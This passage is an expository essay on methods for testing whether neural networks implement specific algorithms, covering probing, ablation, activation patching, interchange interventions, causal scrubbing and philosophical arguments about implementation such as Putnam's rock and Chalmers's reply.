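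The distinction between competence and performance can also become an excuse, because a researcher can blame any failure on an unspecified limit. To be testable, an explanation based on a limit has to predict which inputs will cause errors. Limited memory or output predicts more errors on longer problems, but it cannot explain why GPT-4 decoded a shift of 3 and not a shift of 2, or why BERT failed on a sentence as short as "The judge called the lawyer". The explanation should also predict fewer errors once the limit is eased. Beckmann and colleagues could check this for the taxi network only by strengthening the position signal in its activations while it ran.

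## Interventions on a network's internal states

Researchers can read and overwrite any activation in a network while it runs, which lets them compare two networks whose outputs are identical. Beckmann and colleagues, for example, overwrote activations to strengthen the taxi network's signal for its position. Probing only reads activations, ablation removes some of them, and activation patching replaces them with activations from another run. An interchange intervention makes the same replacement but checks the output against a specific algorithm's prediction, so it tests most directly whether the network follows that algorithm.

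A tiny network is enough to see how these methods differ. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe one that repeats its input *x* by way of three hidden units:

*h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0, *h*₃ = *x*

output = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃ = *x*

Only *h*₃ carries the input to the output. *h*₁ holds the same number, but its outgoing weight is zero. *h*₂ is always zero, although setting it to a nonzero value would change the output.

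### Probing

To build a probe, a researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activations, and trains a small classifier to use those activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. If the probe is accurate on inputs it was not trained on, the activations contain that information in a form a simple classifier can extract.

The network may still make no use of a property that a probe can recover. A probe on *h*₁ would recover *x* perfectly, yet changing *h*₁ never affects the output. Huang and colleagues saw the same problem when they tested written explanations of individual units in GPT-2 XL. One of their main findings, as reported in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), is that a unit's activation can track a concept closely and have little or no effect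 on the model's predictions in tasks that involve the concept. *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) also mentions the worry that a probe may pick up the property from accidental correlations in the probe's own training data.

Another weakness of probing is that a probe can succeed whether a system uses rules or a lookup table. Syst reads three-letter strings with letter-to-sound rules, and List looks up each of the 125 pronunciations. Both have to take in the first letter, so a probe for that letter would succeed on both.

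### Ablation and faithfulness

In an ablation, the researcher removes a component's contribution and measures how much worse the network does. If performance falls, the component was contributing to it. In the three-unit network, setting *h*₃ to zero makes every output zero, while setting *h*₁ or *h*₂ to zero changes nothing. Researchers can also replace the component's activation with its average over many inputs, or with its activation on another randomly chosen input (resampling).

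They can also do the reverse and ablate everything except a proposed circuit. Wang and colleagues did this with GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, on sentences that first mention Mary and John together and then break off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the next word should be "Mary". They proposed a circuit that finds the repeated name and predicts the other one, and replaced all activations outside it with averages. The usual measure of success is the circuit's *faithfulness*:

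faithfulness = (*s*(circuit) − *s*(nothing)) / (*s*(full model) − *s*(nothing))

Here *s* is the score on the task, and *s*(nothing) is the score with every component ablated. On these sentences, the score is usually the logarithm of the odds the model gives "Mary" over "John". It averages about 3.5 in the full model, which means odds of about 33 to 1. If the circuit alone scored 3.0 and the fully ablated model scored 0, the circuit's faithfulness would be 3.0/3.5, or 86%.

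A high score is evidence that the circuit is sufficient for most of the performance on those inputs, but it doesn't show what the circuit does. List's table of pronunciations would score 100% if it were the only part left working, and the whole network always scores 100% when it is treated as the circuit.

Ablation can also miss a component that matters. McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that some components of large language models are normally inactive but take over when an earlier component is ablated. The circuit for names has such backups. A researcher who ablated only the main component might see little change and wrongly conclude that the model did not use it. A null result is therefore weak evidence unless the likely backups are ablated too.

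One can also make the opposite error and overestimate how much of a network's performance a heuristic explains. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 proposal for testing explanations of networks, points out that a network may have one component that applies a heuristic and another that suppresses it where it would fail. On inputs where the heuristic works, the suppressing component only lowers performance, so leaving it out of the circuit raises the score.

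### Patterns of loss and patterns of revision

Even a clean pattern of failures can mislead. Evans had proposed that a speaker who knows the meanings of words, rather than just a list of sentences, should lose all the sentences containing a given word at once. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* recounts Davies's counterexample, a speaker who has only a list but can still lose sentences in this pattern. The speaker's memory is a 10 × 10 grid with one cell for each combination of a name and a predicate, and each cell stores the meaning of one sentence. To stay alive, a cell needs two kinds of nutrient, one that flows along the rows and one that flows along the columns.

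If the supply to John's row fails, the speaker loses all ten sentences about John. If the supply to the column for "is bald" also fails, the speaker loses 19 sentences in total. A speaker with word meanings who forgot "John" and "is bald" would lose the same 19. But the supply lines carry only nutrients, and would work the same way if the cells held telephone numbers. Davies concluded that this causal structure is not sensitive to the information stored in it.

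Similarly, a trained network could easily store many answers separately but have them all depend on one component that only keeps activations at a workable scale. Ablating that component would destroy all of the answers.

This is why Davies asked how the speaker revises. A speaker with word meanings needs one change to give "John" a new meaning, while the speaker with the grid needs ten. Adjusting the nutrients can't help, because changing the amount of a nutrient doesn't turn one meaning into another.

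*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* doubts that this settles the matter, since someone might invent a similar story about revision. If the grid had a mechanism that rewrote the rest of a row whenever one cell changed, the speaker would revise like a rule-user but still answer by looking up cells. I think this example is weaker than the one about nutrients, because the mechanism would have to derive the new meaning of "John is tall" from a correction to "John is bald". It would therefore contain a rule about names, though the speaker would use that rule for learning and not for talking.

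Editing a network's weights is the closest equivalent to revising a person's belief. In 2022, Meng and colleagues developed a method that changes one layer's weights so that a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". If the model stored the tower's location once and used it to answer every related question, the edit should also change its answer about which country the tower is in. Makelov and colleagues cite two studies from 2023 in which such edits often failed to change logically related facts. At first sight, these failures suggest that the models store related facts as separate entries in a list.

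However, they also cite Hase and colleagues, who found that edits work even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. Such an edit may give the model another way to produce "Rome" without changing the stored fact. If the edit then failed to change related answers, that would be weak evidence about how the model stores locations. Editing provides good evidence about a rule only when the researcher has found the right component by some other means.

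### Activation patching

Activation patching changes a state for a single run and does not change the weights. It also avoids the problem of the grid that rewrites its own rows, because one run is too short for the rewriting to happen.

In this procedure, a researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves one component's activation. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the saved one. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component carried something that affects which of the two answers the model gives. In the three-unit network, copying *h*₃ from a run on 5 into a run on 1 changes the output from 1 to 5.

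But this does not show what the component carried. Near the end of the computation, an activation may already contain the answer, and copying it will transfer that answer whatever procedure produced it. If a researcher copies the last internal state of either Syst or List from a run on BAM into a run on DEN, both will output BAM. To tell them apart, the researcher has to copy one step of the proposed rule and predict the result beforehand.

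### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

In an interchange intervention, the researcher makes the same change in the network and in the algorithm that the network supposedly follows. Syst has a state for the first sound of a string. If the researcher copies that state from a run on BAM into a run on DEN, the rule predicts the pronunciation of BEN. List has no such state, so copying its stored pronunciation gives BAM, and copying something irrelevant leaves DEN unchanged.

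Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, state the general condition, called *causal abstraction*. Let *N* be the network, *A* the algorithm and τ the alignment map, which says which value of the algorithm's variables each network state stands for. *A* is an abstraction of *N* if, for every input *x* and every change that sets activations *I* to values *i*,

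τ(*N* run on *x* with *I* set to *i*) = *A* run on τ(*x*) with the matching change.

The network implements the algorithm, relative to that alignment map, if changing the network and then translating the result always gives the same outcome as translating first and then changing the algorithm.

It rarely holds perfectly in a trained network, so researchers report the *interchange intervention accuracy*:

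accuracy = interchanges after which the network and the algorithm give the same output / interchanges tested

For the first sound alone, there are 125 × 125 = 15,625 ways to choose a string to run and a string to copy from. When there are too many pairs to test, researchers use a random sample, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes. They also need to know what score they would get by copying an activation that has no effect. Here it would be 20%, because in a fifth of the pairs the two strings start with the same letter and the rule predicts no change.

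List can also pass this test if the researcher copies a state that only represents part of the input. List must represent the letter B early in its processing, and copying that representation into the run on DEN is the same as giving List the string BEN, which it looks up and pronounces correctly. So the researcher must show that the copied state is the result of a step in the rule.

A correct network can also fail because the researcher looked in the wrong place. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that decides whether two statements, *p* and *q*, are both true. It codes true as 1 and false as 0, has two units, and answers "true" if they add up to more than 1.8:

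*H*₁ = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q*, *H*₂ = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*

The network is right for all four inputs. To test whether *H*₁ stands for *p* and *H*₂ for *q*, we can copy *H*₁ from a run where *p* and *q* are both true into a run where only *q* is true. With the corresponding change, the algorithm has two true statements and outputs "true". The network has 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, and outputs "false". A similar network in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) also gave the right answer for every input but had an interchange accuracy of 81.25%, failing 6 of the 32 possible interchanges.

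The alignment is at fault here. Each unit mixes *p* and *q*, but 0.94*H*₁ + 0.34*H*₂ equals *p*, and −0.34*H*₁ + 0.94*H*₂ equals *q*. These combinations correspond to rotating the two axes by 20 degrees. Copying along the rotated axes gives the right output every time.

### Searching for the alignment

When researchers had to choose alignments by hand, they could miss structure that was there simply by testing the wrong ones, as Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges. Geiger and colleagues developed *distributed alignment search* to find the rotation automatically:

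1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and how many dimensions of that layer each variable may occupy.
2. Use the algorithm to work out the correct output for many interchanges.
3. Rotate the network's activations, swap the dimensions assigned to the variable, rotate back, and let the network finish its run.
4. Adjust the rotation to make the network's outputs closer to the algorithm's. The network's own weights stay fixed.
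5. Repeat, then measure the interchange intervention accuracy.

They tested the search on a task with four objects, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*. The answer is "true" if the pairs (*w*, *x*) and (*y*, *z*) both match or neither does, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. The natural algorithm first checks whether *w* = *x* and whether *y* = *z*, then compares the two results. The search found an alignment with 100% accuracy in the first layer of a small network trained on the task. A brute-force search over groups of whole units reached only 60%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

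They also checked for the problem with List, that the state for "*w* = *x*" might only record which objects *w* and *x* were, before the network had compared them. They tried to split the state into the identities of the two objects and got an accuracy of 51%, about the same as guessing. This is good evidence that the network had already made the comparison and discarded the objects' identities.

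The same check had a different result in BERT. The model had to judge whether one sentence implied another that differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", with or without a "not" that reversed the answer. The search again found an alignment, this time with an algorithm that records whether the first word implies the second. Although the alignment's accuracy was 100%, the apparent record of implication split almost perfectly, at 97–98%, into the identities of the two words. BERT still represented the two words separately at that point, and it might go on to compare them by a rule or by a table of word pairs.

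The search can itself raise the measured accuracy. Geiger and colleagues applied it to untrained networks with random weights, which perform at chance on the task. It found nothing in small layers, but in layers far larger than the 16-number input, the accuracy rose above chance even though there was no algorithm to find. They concluded that the method can't construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. That seems fair for the small layers, but a good score on a very large layer should be compared with the score on an untrained network. The accuracies in the main experiments were also measured on the same interchanges that the search used to fit the rotation. Several different algorithms may even pass the test on the same network, a problem that has its own literature.

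### Causal scrubbing

Distributed alignment search tests a variable or two at a time. Redwood Research wanted to test a whole explanation at once, including its claims about what does not matter. Suppose the explanation says that one component checks whether the first number in a list is greater than 3, and that another component is irrelevant. Causal scrubbing then works as follows:

1. Pick an input and start from the network's output, working backwards.
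2. For a component that the explanation calls relevant, choose another input at random that agrees on the relevant fact. If the original list starts with 5, one that starts with 8 will do.
3. For components it calls irrelevant, use their activations on any random input.
4. Do the same for whatever feeds into each relevant component, until every path reaches the inputs.
5. Run the network with all these replacements, repeat for many inputs, and compare its average performance with the original.

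If the explanation is right, none of this should matter.

The researchers applied the method to *induction* in a small language model with two layers. When a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, such a model tends to predict B. The standard explanation was that one component records which token came before each position, and a second component finds a position preceded by A and copies the token there. This explanation recovered only 35% of the model's performance. When the researchers revised it to let the second component match three tokens in a row instead of one, and added some further routes for information, it recovered 86%. The model apparently did something like the standard procedure, along with a good deal that the standard explanation left out.

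Causal scrubbing can distinguish between algorithms that always give the same answer. Quine doubted that evidence about speakers' judgements could do this. An independent evaluation, *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, used a program that adds four digits from left to right and tested the false explanation that it adds them from right to left. Both orders give the same total, but the program's first step computes the sum of the first two digits. The false explanation allows this value to be swapped for the one from any input whose last two digits have the same sum. These swaps change the total, so the explanation fails the test.

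The evaluation also showed that false explanations can pass. Replacements may improve the network's performance on some inputs and worsen it on others, so that the errors cancel in the average. In the comments, researchers suggested looking at the worst set of permitted replacements, or comparing results input by input. An explanation can also pass because it is too coarse. If it treats a comparison of two numbers as a single step, a program that checks whether 1/*a* is less than 1/*b* passes as one that checks whether *a* is greater than *b*. Breaking the step up would expose the difference.

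The percentage itself is hard to interpret, because it depends on what counts as zero. Redwood Research also studied a small network that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. Its most detailed explanation recovered 72% of the performance, measured by a penalty for wrong or unsure answers called the loss. The original network's loss was 0.0003, the scrubbed network's was 1.22, and swapping the network's outputs at random gave 4.30. The calculation is the same as for faithfulness, with losses as negative scores:

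(4.30 − 1.22) / (4.30 − 0.0003) ≈ 72%

But 26% of the strings were balanced, and a program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of it being balanced would have a loss of only 0.57. With that as the baseline, the score would be (0.57 − 1.22)/(0.57 − 0.0003), or about −114%. This score makes the scrubbed network look worse than it was, because the network was still right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". Its loss was high mainly because it was very confident when it was wrong. Still, depending on the baseline, the same experiment can make an explanation look fairly good or worse than none. The choice of whether to replace activations with zeros, averages or random samples can also change both the circuit's score and the baseline, so faithfulness scores from different ablations are not comparable.

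One of the researchers who developed causal scrubbing wrote a few months later that he did not really know what the numbers meant. He later thought that no one had produced a very faithful explanation of any network beyond toy models, and wished the group had never tried. Another researcher replied that causal scrubbing had confirmed explanations of several small networks, including some that do modular arithmetic, which is compatible with the first researcher's view about networks beyond toy models.

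### States the network never visits

All these methods except probing can put a network into a state that no real input produces. Setting a component to zero may do this, and so may setting it to its average if its activation is always either high or low. The network might then fail for reasons unrelated to the information removed. Redwood Research argued for resampling on these grounds. Researchers usually want to test whether a component's activation carries relevant information about the input, not whether the network could do without the component. Replacing the activation with one from a randomly chosen input removes that information and keeps the activation within its usual range.

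Resampling reduces the problem but does not remove it, because two activations that are each ordinary may never occur together. The test of the most detailed explanation of the bracket network combined activations from up to 51 inputs in one run. With Syst, a researcher can easily check the result of copying the first sound from BAM into DEN by comparing the resulting state with the one that the real string BEN produces. Many experiments have no real input to use for such a comparison.

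A result can also be correct when the intervention creates an unusual state. In the three-unit network, every real input gives a state of the form (*x*, 0, *x*). Copying *h*₃ from a run on 5 into a run on 1 gives (1, 0, 5). No input produces this state, but *h*₃ does carry the signal.

### The dispute over subspace patching

Makelov and colleagues found a more troubling case in the same network. Distributed alignment search copies activations along a direction, which may combine several units. If **v** is a direction of length 1, copying from state **h**′ into state **h** gives

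**h** + ((**h**′ − **h**) · **v**) **v**.

The direction **v** = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines *h*₁ and *h*₂ equally. Copying the component along **v** from a run on 5 into a run on 1 changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. Copying *h*₃ would give the same output. Yet *h*₁ has no effect on the output, and *h*₂ is never active on a real input. The intervention works because the difference in *h*₁ between the two runs switches on *h*₂, which then changes the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the intervention creates the pathway it appears to reveal.

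They looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the sentences about Mary and John. The model's circuit for this task passes on a signal about which of the two names comes first. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for this signal in the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They found another in an *MLP layer*, a block that processes each token separately and that earlier work had judged unimportant for this task. An MLP layer in this model compresses 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three quarters of the 3,072 dimensions are disconnected from everything after them. They then removed the disconnected part of each direction and repeated the experiment. In the residual stream, they counted a part as connected if the components that copy the name could take it as input.

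| Activations copied | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layer, one direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream, one direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect after removing the part that can't influence anything by itself, while the direction in the MLP layer loses most of its effect. Copying the whole MLP layer slightly strengthens the model's preference for the right name.

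Wu and colleagues, who include the developers of distributed alignment search, objected to the word "illusion" because they regard such pathways as facts about how a network represents information. They also argued that the test rejects sound directions. In the three-unit network, they split the direction of *h*₃ into connected and disconnected parts and found that copying along the connected part alone gave 1.8 instead of 5.

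That figure depends on the length of the connected part, which is shorter than the original direction and which Wu and colleagues did not rescale to length 1. With rescaling, copying along it gives 5, and *h*₃ passes. But the misleading combination of *h*₁ and *h*₂ then passes too, because the network has only one output and every direction that affects it has the same connected part. So the toy network supports neither side's view of the test. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the distinction between its directions is artificial, since rotating the hidden units would make the misleading direction the real one.

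The objections to the experiments on real models are stronger. Wu and colleagues consider an interchange accuracy of 4.2% a failure to find anything, given that the model gets 91.6% of the sentences right. A fall in preference can look large even when the model's answer stays the same. For example, the preference halves if the model's probability for the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components usually contribute to a signal, so one that shifts the preference by nearly half is important even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

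They also searched for directions that would make GPT-2 XL place one landmark in another's city, fitting each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to transfer the second fact's answer, so it may not work for any other facts, and it would match a trivial algorithm that returns whatever answer the other run had. This objection seems right, and it undermines the experiment as evidence against a properly run search.

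It doesn't explain the result for names, which Makelov and colleagues tested on new names and sentence templates. They also replaced the MLP layer's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Random weights contain nothing learned about the order of names, so at least some of these directions must be artifacts of the search.

The conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), with Geiger as a new co-author, reported that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits to a small set of examples, and described subspace patching as safer in the residual stream. The two groups' practical advice is largely compatible. A researcher should fit the direction on many examples and test it on new ones, check whether the effect survives without the disconnected part, and find out which components write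 to the direction and which read from it.

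## When several algorithms pass the same intervention test

An interchange intervention tests one algorithm at a time, so even if one algorithm scores perfectly, a different one might score just as well. Philosophers raised an extreme version of this worry long before anyone ran such tests on language models. They argued that almost any object computes almost anything if we may match its states to the steps of a computation however we like.

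### Rocks and walls

Hilary Putnam presented the argument as a proof in his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, restates it before criticising it. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and a simple machine that alternates between two states, A and B, once a minute. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. Call its states during the seven minutes *s*₁ to *s*₇, and define

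A = *s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇

B = *s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆.

The rock now goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the machine does. The same method works for any machine that takes no input. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him could count as running the word processor WordStar.

Chalmers replied that the rock matches only the steps that happened to occur, which form a *trace*, the record of a single run. A description of a machine also covers what it would do from states it never entered, and it requires A to lead to B however the machine came to be in A. If the weather had been slightly different at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state that Putnam's definition doesn't mention. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002), a rejoinder to Chalmers, defends only the weaker claim that every open system implements a machine's trace over a limited period. Implementing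 a trace is not enough to show that a network follows a rule, since a rule has to cover cases that have not come up.

Interchange interventions put Chalmers's demand into practice, because they force a network into states that it would not have entered on the current input.

However, Chalmers found that a system can easily meet the demand by keeping a record of its inputs. He imagined a device that always outputs zero, and another that checks whether a number is prime and then outputs zero either way. If the simple device also has a record of its inputs and a dial with enough settings, it counts as an implementation of the prime checker. It counts because we can match each possible record to a stage of the prime checker's work, although we do all the calculation ourselves when we work out the match.

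Chalmers therefore added that the machine's state must have several parts, each corresponding to a separate region of the physical system. If any property of the whole system could count as a part, this requirement would exclude nothing. A contrived system can still meet it, but only if every part records the previous state of every other part. With three parts, such a system triples in size at each step and is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers wanted to exclude even these impossibly large systems, perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each kind of step, but left the details open. Davies's "causal common factor" is a similar requirement.

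### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested mappings on neural networks small enough to search almost exhaustively, whereas the rock argument did not require its mappings to be tested on anything. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

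The researchers searched in two directions. Starting from circuits, they listed every part of the network that computes XOR on its own, then labelled each unit in it with a logical operation that fits its activations. They found 85 such circuits with an average of about 536 sets of labels each, or 45,543 explanations in total. Starting from algorithms, they took two that compute XOR and looked for groups of units that passed every interchange. One algorithm checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. The other checks for "A without B" and "B without A", and accepts either. Both algorithms had placements in the network that passed every interchange, 159 in total.

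The larger number comes from a weaker test. The search that starts from circuits never swaps activations, so it accepts any label that fits the values a unit takes. Suppose a unit's activation is A + B, which can be 0, 1 or 2. The unit computes "A or B" if we set the threshold between 0 and 1, and "A and B" if we set it between 1 and 2. Swapping activations could help decide between these labels, because replacing a 2 with a 1 should not change the network's output if the unit stands for "or".

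Some explanations that start from algorithms are also more alike than they look. In another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tried all 56 formulas of limited depth and found that four passed. Two of these are "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)". They use the same units and differ only in whether a high activation counts as true or false. The other two repeat a check whose result is already known. So the test excluded 52 formulas, and the four that passed are nearly the same algorithm.

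This does not account for the main example, where two genuinely different algorithms passed. With only four possible inputs, there are just 16 interchanges for each variable, so an algorithm has few chances to fail. But as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 8 to 3,700 in the search from algorithms and from 38 to 910,000 in the search from circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement of one algorithm. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four operations. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

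### How an alignment map can do the computing

Méloux and colleagues matched each variable to a group of whole units. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

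- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in order, with a unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues also proved that a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second one, keeping all inputs distinct, if we ignore rounding. This condition is another form of Chalmers's record of inputs.

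The lookup table List shows how the proof works. It has no separate state for a string's first sound, so it should fail an interchange test of the letter rules. Suppose that its activations are different for each string, and that tiny changes to them do not affect what it says. We can then build a map as follows:

1. Translate List's activations into two coordinates, called "first sound" and "the rest", but let each of them record the whole string. DEN becomes (DEN, DEN) and BAM becomes (BAM, BAM).
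2. Copy the first coordinate from BAM into DEN, which gives (BAM, DEN). No string produces this pair, so we are free to decide which activations it stands for.
3. Work out what the letter rules predict, which is BEN.
4. Let (BAM, DEN) stand for activations very slightly different from List's own activations for BEN. They can't be identical, because the map has to be reversible.
5. Translate back and let List finish. It looks up BEN and pronounces it correctly.

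Of the 15,625 possible pairs, only 125 come from real strings. Once we have done the same for the other 15,500, List scores perfectly as an implementation of the letter rules, although nothing in List has changed. We applied the letter rules ourselves in step 3 and stored the results in the map.

Chalmers thought that this kind of cheating would need an impossibly large system, because every part has to record everything. The proof avoids this problem by treating each activation as a real number with unlimited digits, so one unit can record any amount of information. But real computers round their numbers, and proving that a map exists doesn't provide a way to find it. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the result matters in practice.

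### Perfect scores from untrained models

Sutter and colleagues compared maps of increasing power, from leaving each unit unchanged, through rotations, to reversible neural networks. On Geiger and colleagues' task of comparing two pairs of objects, the natural algorithm's score fell sharply in the network's third layer when the map was a rotation, but was almost perfect in every layer when the map was more powerful. An untrained network with random weights could score over 80%.

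They then tested four sizes of the Pythia language model on the kind of sentence about two people that Wang and colleagues had used with GPT-2 Small. The algorithm again outputs the name that is not repeated. Only the two larger sizes ever learned the task, but with a powerful map, untrained models of all four sizes had perfect interchange accuracy.

An untrained model still can't complete such a sentence by itself. Without an intervention, translating the activations and translating them back cancel out, so the model's output doesn't change. It gives right answers only when a researcher swaps coordinates, so the answers must come largely from the map. Checking that a network can do the task unaided would exclude these models, but not List.

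Powerful maps also have limits. Sutter and colleagues tested an odd algorithm for the matching task that copies the first object and does all the comparing later. A map trained on 1,000 examples scored over 99% on them, but with 1.28 million examples, it never scored above 55% on its training data, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The network had kept its inputs distinct, as the theorem requires, so the map was probably too small to store what it needed.

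### Restricting the map

The most common remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as the rotations in distributed alignment search. A rotation cannot send 15,500 pairs to 15,500 chosen places, so List would fail. It is also plausible that networks store variables in linear form, because each unit starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so the next layer can use such variables directly. But a network can also decode information over several layers, and Sutter and colleagues cite studies that found non-linear representations, particularly in recurrent networks. Other often-cited cases are less clear. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, but a linear map can still pick out the plane containing the circle.

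So assuming linearity needs some independent support in each case, and it does not solve the whole problem. Restricting the test to whole units is even stricter than allowing rotations, and Méloux and colleagues still found rival algorithms under that restriction. The linear maps for Pythia also sometimes scored higher than the model's own task accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can supply part of the answer.

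Another remedy is to test the map on sentences with names that were absent from its training. An ordinary test set is not enough, because the perfect scores for untrained models also came from sentences the map had not been trained on. When the names were new too, accuracy was low. This check is easy to run and would detect a map that simply stored 15,500 answers, but not one that had learned the letter rules and could apply them to new strings.

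We could instead penalize a map for its complexity. The forum post *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* points out that under Putnam's method, the whole numbers "implement" any program if we match step 1 to the number 1, step 2 to the number 2, and so on. Such a map only lists the steps of the computation, so someone has to run the program to write it. By contrast, the map for the letter-rule system Syst only has to point to the part that holds the first sound.

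Results from the largest Pythia model in the study show that a map's complexity is informative, because simpler maps became sufficient as the model learned. An eight-layer map worked almost perfectly at every stage, even before training began. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, roughly in step with its performance on the task. Researchers haven't agreed on how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy justifies, and they never settled the same argument about probes. One possible answer is to measure both complexity and accuracy in bits.

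Comparison with an untrained network can also show that a map is too powerful, as it did with Geiger and colleagues' largest layers. Subtracting the untrained network's score from the trained network's can give strange results, however. The two smallest Pythia models scored lower after full training than before it, perhaps because their activations had bunched together and become harder for the map to separate.

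Finally, we could stop asking for a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that several explanations are acceptable if each helps people predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, have long used both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. This view seems reasonable as long as explanations must allow prediction as well as control. The maps for untrained Pythia models gave researchers full control over the answers, but the algorithm was useless for predicting what those models would do without intervention.

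### Deciding whether two networks share an algorithm

If many descriptions fit one network, comparing descriptions is a poor way to tell whether two networks work alike. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose comparing the networks without describing either algorithm. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

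In practice, they make variants of each network by altering components that do not matter for the task. They then take a network, one of its variants and the other network, and measure how well a linear function can translate between their activations. If the two networks share an algorithm, the variant should be the closer match only about half the time. After *n* rounds of two comparisons each, they calculate

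congruity = 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|,

where *s* is the number of comparisons in which the variant was closer. If the variant is closer in 10 out of 20 comparisons, congruity is 1. If it is closer in 15, congruity is 0.5, and if it is closer in all 20, congruity is 0.

To calibrate their congruity measure, Sun and Toneva designed six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks for each. Four of the algorithms sort the list first, and two detect duplicates by counting. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, but averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and only 0.01 between sorting and counting. On sentences with two names, GPT-2 and Pythia models had a congruity of 0.13 with each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier findings that the families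 use different circuits.

The results for the hand-designed networks are more convincing because the right answer was known. Models in one family also share an architecture and training data, which might make their activations similar whatever algorithm they use. The method also requires researchers to find the circuit first, so that they know which components they can safely alter. Its definition of equivalence works only with a restricted class of alignment maps. If every map is allowed, then by Sutter's theorem almost every network implements almost every algorithm, and the definition can't distinguish between networks that use different ones. Within those limits, such a measure could be useful where networks learn the same task in different ways, as with the Clock and Pizza algorithms for modular addition.

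### Harmless and harmful plurality

Two algorithms can be the same at one level of description and different at another, as the score of 0.43 illustrates. Both sort the list, but in different ways. Similarly, a cash register that carries digits can also be described simply as adding. Chalmers did not see this as a problem, since one computer can run several programs and one program can run another. Shagrir, in *computation implementation cognition*, thinks that simultaneous implementation does undermine the view that running the right computation is enough to have a mind. It is less of a problem for a claim about a rule, because a network can follow a rule that has more than one correct description.

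The two XOR algorithms are harder to dismiss. They give the same outputs on all four inputs, so ordinary tests can't separate them, but their internal steps differ. If a network uses "at least one, and not both" and its check for "at least one" gets stuck on "no", it will fail on two inputs. If it uses the other algorithm and loses its check for "A without B", it will fail on one. Someone who wants to repair or edit the network needs to know which algorithm it uses, but someone who only wants to know whether it follows a rule may not, provided that every remaining candidate is a rule. If a lookup table is still a candidate, that question remains open, so a table or a collection of heuristics is usually the most important alternative to test.

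Having several algorithms pass the same test is most harmful when they disagree about new inputs. For example, two different rules could complete the sentences with two names. One checks whether the *third name mentioned* is the first or second person introduced, and outputs the other person. The other does the same for the *person giving something*. In the standard sentences, the third name mentioned is always the giver, so the two rules' variables always have the same value, and no interchange between such sentences can tell the rules apart. The rules disagree on "Mary and John went to the shop. Mary was tired, so John gave a drink to". The third name here is Mary, so the first rule outputs "John". The second outputs "Mary" because John is the giver.

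## Reading an algorithm from the weights of small networks

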